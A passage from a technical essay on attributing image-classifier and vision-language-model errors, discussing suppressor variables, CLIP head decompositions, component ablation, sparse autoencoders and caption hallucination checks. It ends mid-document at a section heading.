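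Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out which methods do. In their general version of the example, the noise in the two features has a correlation of $c$ and standard deviations of $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the weights of the best possible classifier satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The best classifier uses the suppressor whenever its noise is correlated with the noise in the informative feature. If the correlation is 0.8 and the informative feature has three times as much noise as the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's. Looking only at the highest scores therefore doesn't rule out suppressors.

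Like SHAP and Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, LIME and counterfactual explanations give the suppressor a non-zero score. Counterfactual explanations look for the smallest change to an input that would change the label. A method that highlights the suppressor also passes deletion tests, because removing the suppressor makes the classifier worse.

Plausible replacements, which take the visible features into account, don't help much either. For the dark cow in bright sun, with the light varying as before, they change the cow's Shapley value from +2 to about −0.39 and the background's from −3 to about −0.61. The cow no longer looks misleading, but the background gets most of the credit for a fact about the cow's coat.

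A few methods do return zero. One of them, Pattern, computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output over the whole dataset. In the cow example, the output equals $z$, which is independent of the light, so the background gets exactly 0. But Pattern gives each feature only one score for the whole dataset, so it can't explain why the network failed on the cow under the tree.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested the methods on synthetic images of 8 × 8 pixels. A class signal appeared in the upper and lower left of each image, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A good classifier could therefore use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths,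 trained linear classifiers, and checked whether each method ranked the pixels with class signal above the rest.

The classifiers were nearly perfect at the highest signal strength, but many explanations were not. LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time, levelled off at a ranking score of around 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some methods gave the upper right of the image, which held only the distractor, much more importance than the lower left, which held only signal. Pattern and three related methods came close to a perfect score.

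The benchmark favours Pattern, though, because its definition of a correct answer is almost the same as covariance with the class. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two of the successful methods, produce a separate map for each image, but Wilming and colleagues observed that these maps closely matched the global ones and barely resembled the image they were supposed to explain. Photographs also lack the fixed layout of the synthetic images. A cow can stand anywhere in a photograph, so the brightness of a single pixel may have almost no association with "cow" even when the pixel shows part of one. The criterion makes more sense for regions or named properties than for pixels.

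It is also unclear how often suppressors matter in practice. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) names background elements that represent lighting as possible suppressors in image data, and objects that partly cover the animal could also be suppressors. Wilming, Budding and colleagues concede that the size of the effect is hard to estimate and probably differs a lot between applications.

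### The reply that the scores describe the network

A defender of attribution methods can answer that the −3 is correct. The network does subtract the background's brightness, and the score accurately predicts what happens when someone replaces the background and leaves the cow alone. On this view, the critics are faulting a score that describes the network for not showing whether background brightness is associated with coat colour, which is a fact about the data.

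This reply seems right, and it matters for debugging. An engineer who wants to know why a sunlit field spoils a prediction needs a method that reports the background's influence, which a score of 0 would hide. But the reply is incompatible with the labelling premise, because if the score only describes what the network does with the background, its sign can't also show whether the background was good evidence.

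How the network responds to a brighter field depends on what else changes in the photograph. Brightening only the field lowers the output, but stronger sunlight brightens the cow and the field equally and leaves the output unchanged. *Explainable AI needs formalization* uses a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Both changes are easy to make to a real photograph, and together they would show that the network is correcting for light, which the score of −3 alone does not show.

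The paper's proposed remedy is to define the question before designing the method. A developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, while a doctor needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on features without biological relevance. A single score per feature cannot answer both questions. Defining the question first is sensible, but it leaves much of the work undone, because answering the doctor's question also requires knowing how the data were produced.

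The reply also assumes that the scores are faithful to the network, which is doubtful for image classifiers. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their ranking score for telling the two animals apart fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when they were tested on pictures where the watermark no longer matched the class.

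When a test image had a watermark, five attribution methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether it had been class-related or evenly spread in training explained at most 3%.

Some of the importance assigned to watermarks may be deserved. A network trained on evenly spread watermarks might use them as suppressors, to recover the image underneath, and a watermark might disrupt the predictions of a network that was never trained on them. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, so the results don't show whether the watermark raised or lowered the network's output. When they inverted the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values instead of bright ones, the pictures showed the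 same things and the networks performed about as well, but GradientSHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. This result is harder to justify. The baseline may be partly responsible, since an input of zeros means black in one encoding and white in the other. In that case the scores are accurate only as a comparison with a baseline that the user may not know about.

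### Dependence between features and interaction in the network

Requiring each feature to have its own association with the label can also exclude real evidence. Suppose a picture shows two lamps, each red or green with equal probability, and the label is whether their colours match. Neither lamp's colour alone is associated with the label, but the two together determine it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept this objection to scoring features one at a time and look for a method that considers combinations without crediting suppressors.

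They attribute the problem to collider bias. The cow's brightness has two causes, the coat and the light, so once someone knows that brightness, learning that the light is strong makes a dark coat more likely, even though light and coat are unrelated. Martin and Haufe's version of the Shapley value avoids this bias by treating the other features as if someone had set their values, which cuts them off from their usual causes. If background brightness stands for the light, the background in the example gets 0 and the cow about −0.39.

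These scores no longer add up to the output of −1, so the method does not satisfy completeness. It also describes how the features relate to the true label, not how a particular network made its error. Finally, it requires a causal diagram in which each variable has the same meaning throughout the dataset. Martin and Haufe note that this is typically not true of images.

In both the lamp and cow examples, two features are more useful together than separately, but for different reasons. The rule for the lamps contains an interaction, since the effect of one lamp's colour depends on the other's. The rule for the cow is a plain subtraction, and the background is useful because its brightness and the cow's are statistically dependent, meaning they vary together across the pictures. Interaction is a property of the function that a network computes, while dependence is a property of the pictures.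 If a farmer photographed every cow under the same studio lamp, the dependence would disappear but the network's formula would stay the same.

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, measure the two separately. Let $v$ be the share of the label's variance that the best possible predictor explains from a given set of features. Their method, DIP, fits the best additive predictor $g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$ and calls whatever it misses $h$. When the label has a variance of 1, the extra predictive power of the pair is

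$$v(1,2) - v(1) - v(2) = \mathrm{Var}(h) - D$$

$$D = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[g_1 \mid x_2]\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(E[g_2 \mid x_1]\big) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1, g_2)$$

$\mathrm{Var}(h)$ is the part due to interaction, and $D$ is the part due to dependence. The first two terms of $D$ measure how well each feature can substitute for the other, and they always reduce the gain from having both. The covariance is negative when the two contributions tend to move in opposite directions, as they do when strong light raises the cow's term and lowers the background's.

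The arithmetic is simple if the light is either dim or bright, with $d = \pm 1$ equally likely. Then $D$ is 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the two examples compare as follows:

| | Cow and background | Two lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the first feature alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Explained by the second feature alone | 0 | 0 |
| Explained by both | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from interaction | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from dependence | 0.5 | 0 |

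The four-picture check would detect the interaction between the lamps but not the dependence between cow and background, because it tests only the network. If the result is zero, an engineer can conclude that the terms are additive, but not that each one is evidence by itself.

DIP is limited for this purpose because it describes the best predictor for a whole dataset, not one network's output on one image, and König and colleagues tested it on wine ratings and house prices, not images. But it shows that measuring how well each set of features predicts the label is not enough. In one of their examples, two features interact and are correlated, and the gain from the interaction equals the loss from the correlation. As a result, each feature explains half the variance alone and the two explain all of it together, just as they would if their contributions were independent.

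## Separating correct and misleading contributions inside the network

So far, every method has divided the image. An engineer can also divide the network into components and ask which ones raised the margin and which lowered it. In some networks the score is a sum over components for any image, so this approach initially looks more promising.

### An exact sum in CLIP

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, derived such a sum for the versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer. The transformer turns each patch of the picture into a vector and adds one extra vector, the class token, whose final value becomes the picture's embedding. Each layer has an attention part, made of several heads, which moves information between the vectors, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each vector separately. Both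 parts compute an update and add it to the existing class token. After $L$ layers the class token is therefore

$$z^L = z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^l$$

where $z^0$ is its starting value, $a^l$ the attention update in layer $l$ and $m^l$ the MLP update. The attention update is itself a sum over heads $h$ and positions $i$:

$$a^l = \sum_h \sum_i \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

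Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that the head gives to position $i$, and $W^{l,h}$ is a fixed matrix.

CLIP scores a class by comparing the picture's embedding with a caption's. Let $c_j$ be what component $j$ adds to the embedding, and let $t$ stand for a caption embedding of length 1. The "cow" score minus the "camel" score is then

$$s_{\text{cow}} - s_{\text{camel}} = \frac{1}{\lVert \sum_j c_j \rVert} \sum_j \langle c_j,\; t_{\text{cow}} - t_{\text{camel}} \rangle$$

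Each term is a component's direct effect on the final representation, which excludes its influence through later components. The formula resembles the sum premise, with components in place of features, but changing one component slightly rescales the others because the divisor and a normalisation step before the final projection both depend on all the components.

Gandelsman and colleagues used ablation to test which direct effects matter, replacing them with their averages over ImageNet and measuring the change in accuracy. Replacing the direct effects of all the MLPs at once lowered accuracy by only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points in three sizes of CLIP. Replacing those of all the attention layers except the last four also had little effect. In ViT-L, the middle size, nearly all of the direct contribution to the score therefore comes from the 64 heads in the last four layers, which are few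 enough for a person to examine individually.

Whether an output can be written as a sum of separate contributions depends on the architecture. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) point out in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* that this fails for ResNet-based versions of CLIP. These models also add updates to a running total, but they apply a ReLU after each addition, and the ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. Only the last block and the attention step after it can be split exactly.

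### Why the terms still depend on one another

The terms of an exact sum can still depend on each other, because each layer takes as input what the earlier layers added. Suppose an early head detects sand and contributes −0.2 to the margin directly. A later head receives this information and contributes −1.8, and everything else contributes +1, so the margin is −1.

| Edit | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
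| Remove the early head's direct effect only | −0.8 |
| Remove the later head's direct effect only | +0.8 |
| Remove the early head from the whole computation | +1 |

The early head's term is −0.2, but the error would not occur without that head. Gandelsman and colleagues state that their analysis ignores such indirect effects. The small direct effect of the MLPs likewise does not show how much they affect later heads.

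If an engineer edits only direct effects, the removal premise holds almost by construction, since the other terms stay the same apart from the rescaling. The labelling premise becomes the problem, because a late head's term can depend on the whole photograph. In a network like model C, which misclassifies a large animal on sand, one head could contribute −4 whenever the cow and the sand appear together. The sum over heads would still be exact, but a single term would contain the interaction between cow and sand.

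Dividing the sum by position instead of by head doesn't avoid this. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so covering the sand shifts weight to the cow, much as the group weights do in Sum-of-Parts. The vector at a sandy position has also exchanged information with the cow's patches in every earlier layer. Still, the position terms seem fairly local in practice. Gandelsman and colleagues used them to outline the named object in ImageNet pictures and classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for Grad-CAM.

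They tested the effect of misleading backgrounds on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land. They first found the captions that best matched the variation in each head's output. Some heads had a clear theme, such as colours, shapes or places, and others did not. They then picked the place-related heads by hand and replaced those heads' direct effects with averages. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in per cent before and after this replacement.

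| Picture | ViT-L before | ViT-L after | ViT-H before | ViT-H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1 | 92.1 | 69.8 | 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2 | 77.8 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 47.7 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 87.9 |
| Landbird on land | 94.8 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 98.0 |

Removing the place-related contributions seems to correct errors in ViT-L, since accuracy rises where the background was misleading and barely changes elsewhere. In the larger ViT-H, accuracy for waterbirds on water falls by 7.5 points, presumably because the water had helped the model classify them. Some of the gain for ViT-L may also have little to do with places, since ablating ten random heads raised the accuracy of the worst group from 47.7% to 57.7% in the best of five attempts.

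### Locate-Then-Correct

Choosing heads by hand is slow and somewhat subjective. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, automate it with a method called Locate-Then-Correct. It starts from each head's direct effect on the correct class minus its effect on the rival class, and assumes that the total splits into three parts:

$$V = V_Y + a\,V_S + \varepsilon$$

$V_Y$ comes from target heads, which represent the bird, and $V_S$ comes from spurious heads, which represent the background. The sign $a$ is +1 if the background usually goes with this kind of bird and −1 if it doesn't. The residual $\varepsilon$ covers the contributions of the MLPs and minor heads, which Yeo and colleagues assume are small. When the bird and background are mismatched, $a = -1$, so $V_Y$ is the correct part of the score and $-V_S$ is the misleading part.

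The next step is to identify which heads belong to which part. When bird and background match, both kinds of head support the same answer and are hard to tell apart, so Yeo and colleagues use only mismatched pictures. They compare the pictures CLIP misclassified with those it classified correctly. If the split is correct, the spurious heads outweighed the target heads in the misclassified pictures, and the reverse was true in the others.

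For each picture, the method records only the head with the largest contribution. A head's share of a group is the fraction of the group's pictures for which it is recorded. The method subtracts each head's share among the correct answers from its share among the errors, and the head counts as spurious if the difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold is one divided by the number of heads with a nonzero share. With ten such heads, the threshold is 0.1, so a head with a share of 0.5 among the errors and 0.2 among the correct answers counts as spurious. Reversing the subtraction finds the target heads.

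Locating heads only on mismatched pictures matters much more for the smallest model, ViT-B, than for the larger ones. When Yeo and colleagues used the full dataset instead, the method confused ViT-B's target heads with spurious ones, and worst-group accuracy after correction fell from 73.3% to 15%.

This contrast can find heads that carry the background, but it can't explain a particular mistake. If reeds hide half of a waterbird, the target heads contribute less, so the background heads make up a larger share of the total even if they contribute no more than usual. The error then comes from weak evidence for the right class, as with the missing purse buckles.

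The correction first replaces the spurious heads' outputs with their averages, then strengthens the target heads. For the second step, GPT-4o, a language model, lists visual differences between the classes, and CLIP's text encoder turns each difference into a direction in the embedding space. The method then doubles the part of a target head's output that lies along that direction. Oddly, the paper's example of such a difference is "water background" against "land background", the cue that the first step is meant to suppress.

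Yeo and colleagues tested both steps on Waterbirds and on GenderBias-VL, a set of generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. For GenderBias-VL, the table shows the accuracy gap between men and women, averaged over the ten most biased occupations.

| Edit | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy (B / L / H) | Occupations, gender gap (B / L / H) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 / 44.5 / 50.3 | 74.0 / 54.7 / 67.7 |
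| Ablate spurious heads | 62.5 / 51.8 / 60.5 | 43.9 / 43.7 / 59.5 |
| Strengthen target heads | 67.3 / 72.9 / 69.7 | 18.2 / 24.8 / 30.3 |
| Both | 73.3 / 74.6 / 71.3 | 10.0 / 18.0 / 27.4 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 / 15.2 / 43.1 | 30.5 / 35.3 / 33.4 |

The full method works well on both tasks, but subtraction is the less effective of its two parts. For ViT-L on Waterbirds, ablating the spurious heads accounts for 7.3 of the 30.1 points gained. This is likely both because the ablated heads held only part of the misleading contribution and because the remaining evidence for the bird was often too weak to produce the correct label on its own.

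Editing random heads is a useful control. On Waterbirds it makes CLIP worse than before, so the choice of heads clearly matters. On the occupations, editing random heads reduces the gap in all three models by more than ablating the supposedly spurious heads does. A gap is a difference between two accuracies, so it also shrinks when an edit makes the model worse for the favoured gender. The fall from 74.0 to 10.0 is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the method found and removed a gender contribution. Across all occupations the gap fell from 16.3 to 9.4 for ViT-B, and by 3 to 5 points for the other two models.

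The gains were also much smaller on CounterAnimal, which contains photographs of animals in unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP had more classes to choose from in this test, all 1,000 in ImageNet. Ablating the spurious heads found on Waterbirds and strengthening target heads raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points.

### Heads that connect the bird with its background

Yeo and colleagues also investigated what the ablated heads represent. They changed the task from naming the bird to naming the background and located the heads that contributed most. On Waterbirds, these differed from the heads the method had marked as spurious. Ablating them sharply reduced CLIP's ability to name the background, much more than ablating the marked heads did. The marked heads also mattered little when CLIP had to name both the bird and the background, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean".

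Yeo and colleagues conclude that the marked heads encode the association between background and bird, roughly the step from "water" to "waterbird". As further evidence, a map of the image patches that produce these heads' contribution to "landbird" highlights both the bird and the background. The heads' output also resembles the words for both in the picture's caption, while the output of target heads mostly resembles the words for the bird.

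This is awkward for the assumed split, which has one part for the bird and another for the background. To see how awkward, fix the quantity as the "waterbird" score minus the "landbird" score, and consider three heads that the contrast could all mark as spurious:

- The first contributes +1 on water and −1 on land, whichever bird is there. It fits the split exactly.
- The second does the same but also adds 0.5 for a waterbird and subtracts 0.5 for a landbird. For a waterbird on land it contributes −0.5, and ablating it removes some correct evidence along with the misleading evidence.
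- The third contributes −2 for a waterbird on land and nothing otherwise. Its term belongs to the combination and can't be divided between bird and background.

The maps and captions count against the first possibility but don't distinguish the second from the third. Applying the four-picture check to a single head's direct effect, with two birds and two backgrounds, could distinguish them. Waterbirds suits this check because its birds are cut-outs, so the same bird can be pasted onto both backgrounds.

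Yeo and colleagues found no separate association heads for the occupations. The heads that linked gender to occupation were the same ones that represented gender, so ablating them also removes information about gender that another task might need. Yeo and colleagues suggest that CLIP may have separate heads for the background because it fills more of the picture than gender does.

### A sum fitted to random ablations

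To capture a component's influence through later ones as well, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablated components and ran the whole network again. Their method, COAR, sets a random 5% or 10% of the components to zero, records the margin on one picture, and repeats this 50,000 to 200,000 times. It then fits the linear formula

$$m(C') \approx b + \sum_{j \notin C'} w_j$$

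where $C'$ is the set of ablated components and $w_j$ is the attribution score of component $j$. LIME does much the same with masked parts of a picture.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is misspecified, because components in a deep network interact and a sum cannot represent those interactions. It still predicts quite well. For a ResNet-50 with 22,720 convolutional filters, the average correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.65 on new random ablations of 5% of the filters. Scores from ablating one filter at a time, the counterpart of occlusion, reached only 0.34. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.74 when 10% of the filters were ablated and 0.68 when 15% were.

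A linear fit can correlate well with the measured margins even when components interact. One reason is that each score is an average over thousands of random contexts, in which many interactions partly cancel. Another is that random ablations seldom remove the same small group of components together. Suppose two filters can replace each other, so that the margin falls by 1 only if both are missing. If each is missing independently 5% of the time, the best linear fit gives each filter a score of 0.05. It predicts a fall of about 0.1 when both are missing, although the real fall is 1. Both are missing in only one trial out of 400, so in a network with thousands of other filters that have their own effects, this error would hardly lower the correlation.

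COAR's estimates can therefore be accurate for random ablations but wrong for the few components an engineer wants to remove together. A correlation of 0.65 also means the estimates account for only about 42% of the variation. The rest could come from interactions or from noise in the fit. Setting filters to zero, like placing black squares on a photograph, also produces internal activity the network never had in training. Shah and colleagues warn that zeroing a component isn't the same as removing it.

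They then used the scores to correct individual errors. They compared one misclassified picture with a small random sample of others, and ablated the components that lowered the margin on the misclassified picture but had little effect on the others. In their main example, ablating three filters changed the model's label for a picture from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen" without changing the average margin on the training and validation sets.

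But average accuracy hides the edit's side effects, because they are concentrated in the kind of picture it was meant to fix. The pictures whose margins changed most, for better or worse, contained things similar to those in the corrected picture, such as other pen-like objects, while pictures whose margins stayed the same looked unlike it. Some of the similar pictures got worse, evidently because the three filters had helped the network classify them.

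Shah and colleagues could correct every misclassified picture in the ImageNet validation set, one at a time, with a median accuracy loss of at most 0.2%. This is impressive as editing, but it weakens the case that the ablated filters caused the errors. Some ImageNet errors come from missing evidence or debatable labels, and those pictures may contain nothing misleading. If ablation can "correct" these errors too, then a successful correction shows that the margin was easy to push across zero, not necessarily that the ablated filters were misleading.

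Edits that target a whole group of errors are more informative because they have to work on images not used to choose the components.

| Source of the errors | Components ablated | Accuracy on the affected pictures | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds in Waterbirds | 210 | 64% to 83% | No loss in average accuracy |
| Underrepresented group in CelebA, a set of faces | 26 | 47% to 85% | 5% lower test accuracy |
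| A blue square planted in "airplane" pictures | 25 | 37% to 84% | At most 1% |

The planted square gives the clearest result. The edit raised the correlation between the network's outputs on paired pictures with and without the square from 0.41 to 0.92. Nothing in the scene depends on the square, so there was little reason for the network to process it together with other features. The same was true of Alavi's artificial marks, whose effects were nearly additive. The faces may be closer to ordinary photographs, and the edit had a drawback there.

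### Units that respond to several things

A signed score for a head or a filter is easiest to interpret if the unit responds to one thing, but many units respond to several. Bu and Gandelsman note that CLIP has few heads compared with the number of concepts it has learned, so each head must handle several concepts. They divided the contributions more finely, into those of pairs of one neuron and one head. One neuron responded to butterflies, and its pairing with a certain head responded mainly to butterflies on clothing. Even so, some of the images that activated these pairs most strongly were unrelated to the other images.

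A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that several neurons share. Suppose two neurons represent three features:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cow's hide | 1 | 0 |
| Sand | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Palm tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first neuron takes part in all three features. Setting it to zero erases the hide and also distorts the sand and the palm tree. Its term in a sum mixes evidence about the cow with evidence about the beach, so we can't call the term correct or misleading.

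Sparse autoencoders try to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activity $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In one common version,

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of a long list and sets the others to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. The entries of $z$ are called sparse features. In the example, a good autoencoder would have one each for hide, sand and palm tree.

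*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) trained such autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and annotated about 6,600 sparse features by hand. One feature in an early layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only when a corner lay neatly within a patch, and one in a later layer responded to the foreheads of various animals. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 outside participants rated sparse features as easier to interpret than neurons in every layer, though the middle layers were harder to understand than the others.

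Kim and colleagues also tested whether a small selection of sparse features could reproduce the network's score for a class. They kept the selected features, replaced the others with their median values, and measured the share of the score that remained, averaged over selections of different sizes. The average was 94.1% for sparse features and 61.4% for neurons in a standard vision transformer, and 82.3% and 32.4% in CLIP. The sparse features evidently capture much of what drives the class score. But a selection that reproduces the "camel" score of the cow on the beach reproduces the error without showing which features were misleading.

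The group also used sparse features to reduce spurious correlations in ImageNet classifiers, with a person choosing the edits. Higher accuracy after such an edit would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that a sparse feature contains only the spurious cue, just as Locate-Then-Correct's success didn't show this for its heads. A sparse feature that isolated sand would have to respond equally strongly with and without the cow, and ablating it would have to leave the other features' contributions unchanged. The TopK rule makes these conditions harder to meet because it keeps only $k$ features active, so when the sand is removed from the photograph, another feature can become active instead. The autoencoder also leaves out part of the activity, up to 15% of the variance in Kim and colleagues' models, which may include some of the misleading evidence.

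A feature's location can also be misleading. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, point out that a sparse feature's activity in a transformer can be scattered over distant parts of an image, because attention has already mixed information between patches. For example, a feature that is active on sand may be responding to a cow standing on it. Kim et al. therefore trace each feature's activity back to the pixels that caused it and use those pixels to interpret the feature.

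### Decomposing contributions instead of activity

A sparse feature can be strongly active and still have no effect on the answer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies a sparse autoencoder to contributions instead of activity. Its method, CODEC, uses Integrated Gradients to measure how much each position in a hidden layer contributed to the highest logit. It then adds up the contributions within each channel (the output of one convolutional filter across the picture) to get one signed number per channel. The autoencoder breaks down these numbers, collected from 50,000 ImageNet pictures, into modes, which are sets of channels that tend to contribute together.

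In a ResNet-50, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activity was, and increasingly so in later layers. Melander and colleagues also added up each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels with large positive totals also had large negative ones. This relationship weakened with depth, so later channels' contributions tended to be mostly positive or mostly negative. That should make it easier to sort components into helpful and harmful ones, although a channel can still contribute consistently in one direction because it responds to a combination of features, such as cow and sand.

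The modes also helped control the network. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely tied to "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left others largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 classes, modes found from contributions identified the channels necessary for each class more reliably than modes found from activity. The results for a vision transformer were weaker, which Melander and colleagues attribute partly to their simple way of adding up contributions across patches.

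Using the highest logit as the target is a drawback for studying errors. When a network labels the cow on the beach "camel", positive contributions are those that supported "camel", and the cow's shape should appear among the negative contributions if it counted against that answer. The published modes leave this evidence out because they use only channels whose total contribution was positive. The method doesn't require this, so an engineer who knows the true label could use the margin as the target and keep both signs, though Integrated Gradients would still divide any interaction between channels by its own rule.

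## Answers and captions that are right in one part and wrong in another

The caption "a dog and a frisbee on a lawn", written for a photograph with no frisbee, is easy to split into true and false statements. As noted in the first section, this doesn't mean the false statement has a separate cause.

### Checking a caption claim by claim

Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, automate the sorting of statements in three steps. A language model splits an answer at its punctuation and keeps only the parts that describe the picture, leaving out commentary and background knowledge. It then breaks these parts into atomic facts, which are minimal statements about one object, attribute or relation. Finally, a visual entailment model, which predicts whether a picture supports a sentence, checks each fact separately. For $n$ facts $e_1$ to $e_n$ and a picture $I$, the score is

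$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e_i, I)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the picture supports the fact and 0 otherwise. The general formula allows different weights for different facts, but Jing and colleagues set them all to 1.

This score is a sum with one term per claim, and each term depends only on that claim and the picture. But the terms are judgments about the finished text, and the scoring procedure makes them additive for any caption, however the model produced it.

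Even the verdicts can depend on one another. "A brown dog chases a red frisbee on a lawn" contains six facts: there is a dog, a frisbee and a lawn, the dog is brown, the frisbee is red, and the dog is chasing the frisbee. If the image has no frisbee, three of the six are false and the caption scores 0.5. "A brown dog and a frisbee on a lawn" invents the same frisbee but scores 0.75, because only one of its four facts is false.

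Some verdicts are also wrong. When Jing and colleagues compared several verifiers with human annotators, the best one judged 85.07% of the facts correctly. At that rate, a caption with ten facts would get one or two wrong verdicts on average.

### How one statement affects the next

A vision-language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe each step as a random draw:

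$$y_t \sim p(y_t \mid v, h, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $v$ is the picture, $h$ the earlier conversation, $x$ the current question and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer already written. The logarithm of the whole answer's probability is then

$$\log p(y) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid v, h, x, y_{<t})$$

A caption's log-probability is a sum with one term per token, but every term after the first depends on the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives "frisbee" a probability of 0.4 after "a dog leaps at a" and 0.05 after "a dog lies beside a". If the photograph shows a dog leaping but no frisbee, the correct verb has made the error eight times as likely as "lies beside" would have. Checking each claim separately would mark the verb correct and the noun wrong, but would not show that the verb made the noun more likely.

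Some evidence suggests that harmless-looking words have such effects. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared caption continuations of matched length after a neutral opening and after one with extra descriptive detail but no additional objects. The share of captions with a nonexistent object rose from 20.00% to 31.67%, but the share of object mentions that were false barely changed, from 23.70% to 24.10%. So the detailed opening probably didn't make each mention less reliable. It may have led the model to mention more objects, or spread the false ones over more captions.

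An early false statement can have a much larger effect. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this in text-only models in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with more false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%, so missing knowledge can't explain most of them.

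Zhong and colleagues tested models with pictures on 4,973 questions. They asked each question on its own, and again after a conversation in which the model appeared to have already described the picture falsely. ChatGPT had written these descriptions to contradict the correct answer. Two further versions replaced the false description with a true one or with an irrelevant exchange. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the models:

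| Model | Question alone | After a false description | After a true description | After an irrelevant exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 71.24 | 14.96 | 89.28 | 65.35 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 62.12 | 21.40 | 75.39 | 56.46 |
| CogVLM | 75.17 | 2.63 | 93.20 | 74.68 |

The irrelevant exchange did little harm, so the longer conversation can't account for the drop. LLaVA-1.5 gave the planted falsehood as its answer to 78% of the questions it had answered correctly when they were asked alone.

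These numbers don't measure how often errors spread in ordinary use, because the false descriptions targeted the question that followed. The models are also old, and they differed a lot, with GPT-4V falling only from 60.49% to 52.00%. But in a smaller test that used the models' own false descriptions, more than 59% of the answers repeated the earlier error, on questions the models could answer correctly when asked alone.

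Ignoring the earlier text would be a poor remedy because the true description helped nearly as reliably as the false one hurt. Zhong and colleagues instead mix the logits computed with and without the conversation, giving more weight to those without it when the answer seems to depend on the picture. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after a false description from 14.96% to 32.84%, still less than half its accuracy with no description.

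Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* that false objects become more common towards the end of a caption. Early errors might cause later ones, or the model might run out of visible things to mention. To find out which, the researchers sampled several versions of a caption's second sentence, used an object detector to choose one without false objects, and let the model continue as usual. The later sentences then contained fewer false objects and more real ones. Intervening only in the third sentence had a similar effect.

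This supports the idea that errors spread, although the replacement sentence may have differed in other ways from the one the model would have written. It also shows a problem with the removal premise. Deleting the frisbee from a finished caption leaves in place any later sentence that the frisbee caused, but removing it while the model is still writing can change the rest of the caption, including the parts that were true.

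To measure the picture's influence on one word, Chen and colleagues keep the preceding text fixed. They compare the logits of a real object $g$ and an absent object $h$ under the original input and a contrasting one, such as a distorted picture:

$$\text{CGM}(g,h) = \big[z(g) - z(h)\big] - \big[z'(g) - z'(h)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the original logits and $z'$ the contrasting ones. The result is the change in the margin between two candidate words, and it is positive if the real object's margin is larger with the original picture than with the distorted one. But it applies only to the text that Chen and colleagues held fixed, and the picture might matter less after a different opening. An engineer could test this by varying the text as well and applying the four-picture check with picture and text as the two features.

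### Failing to see or failing to know

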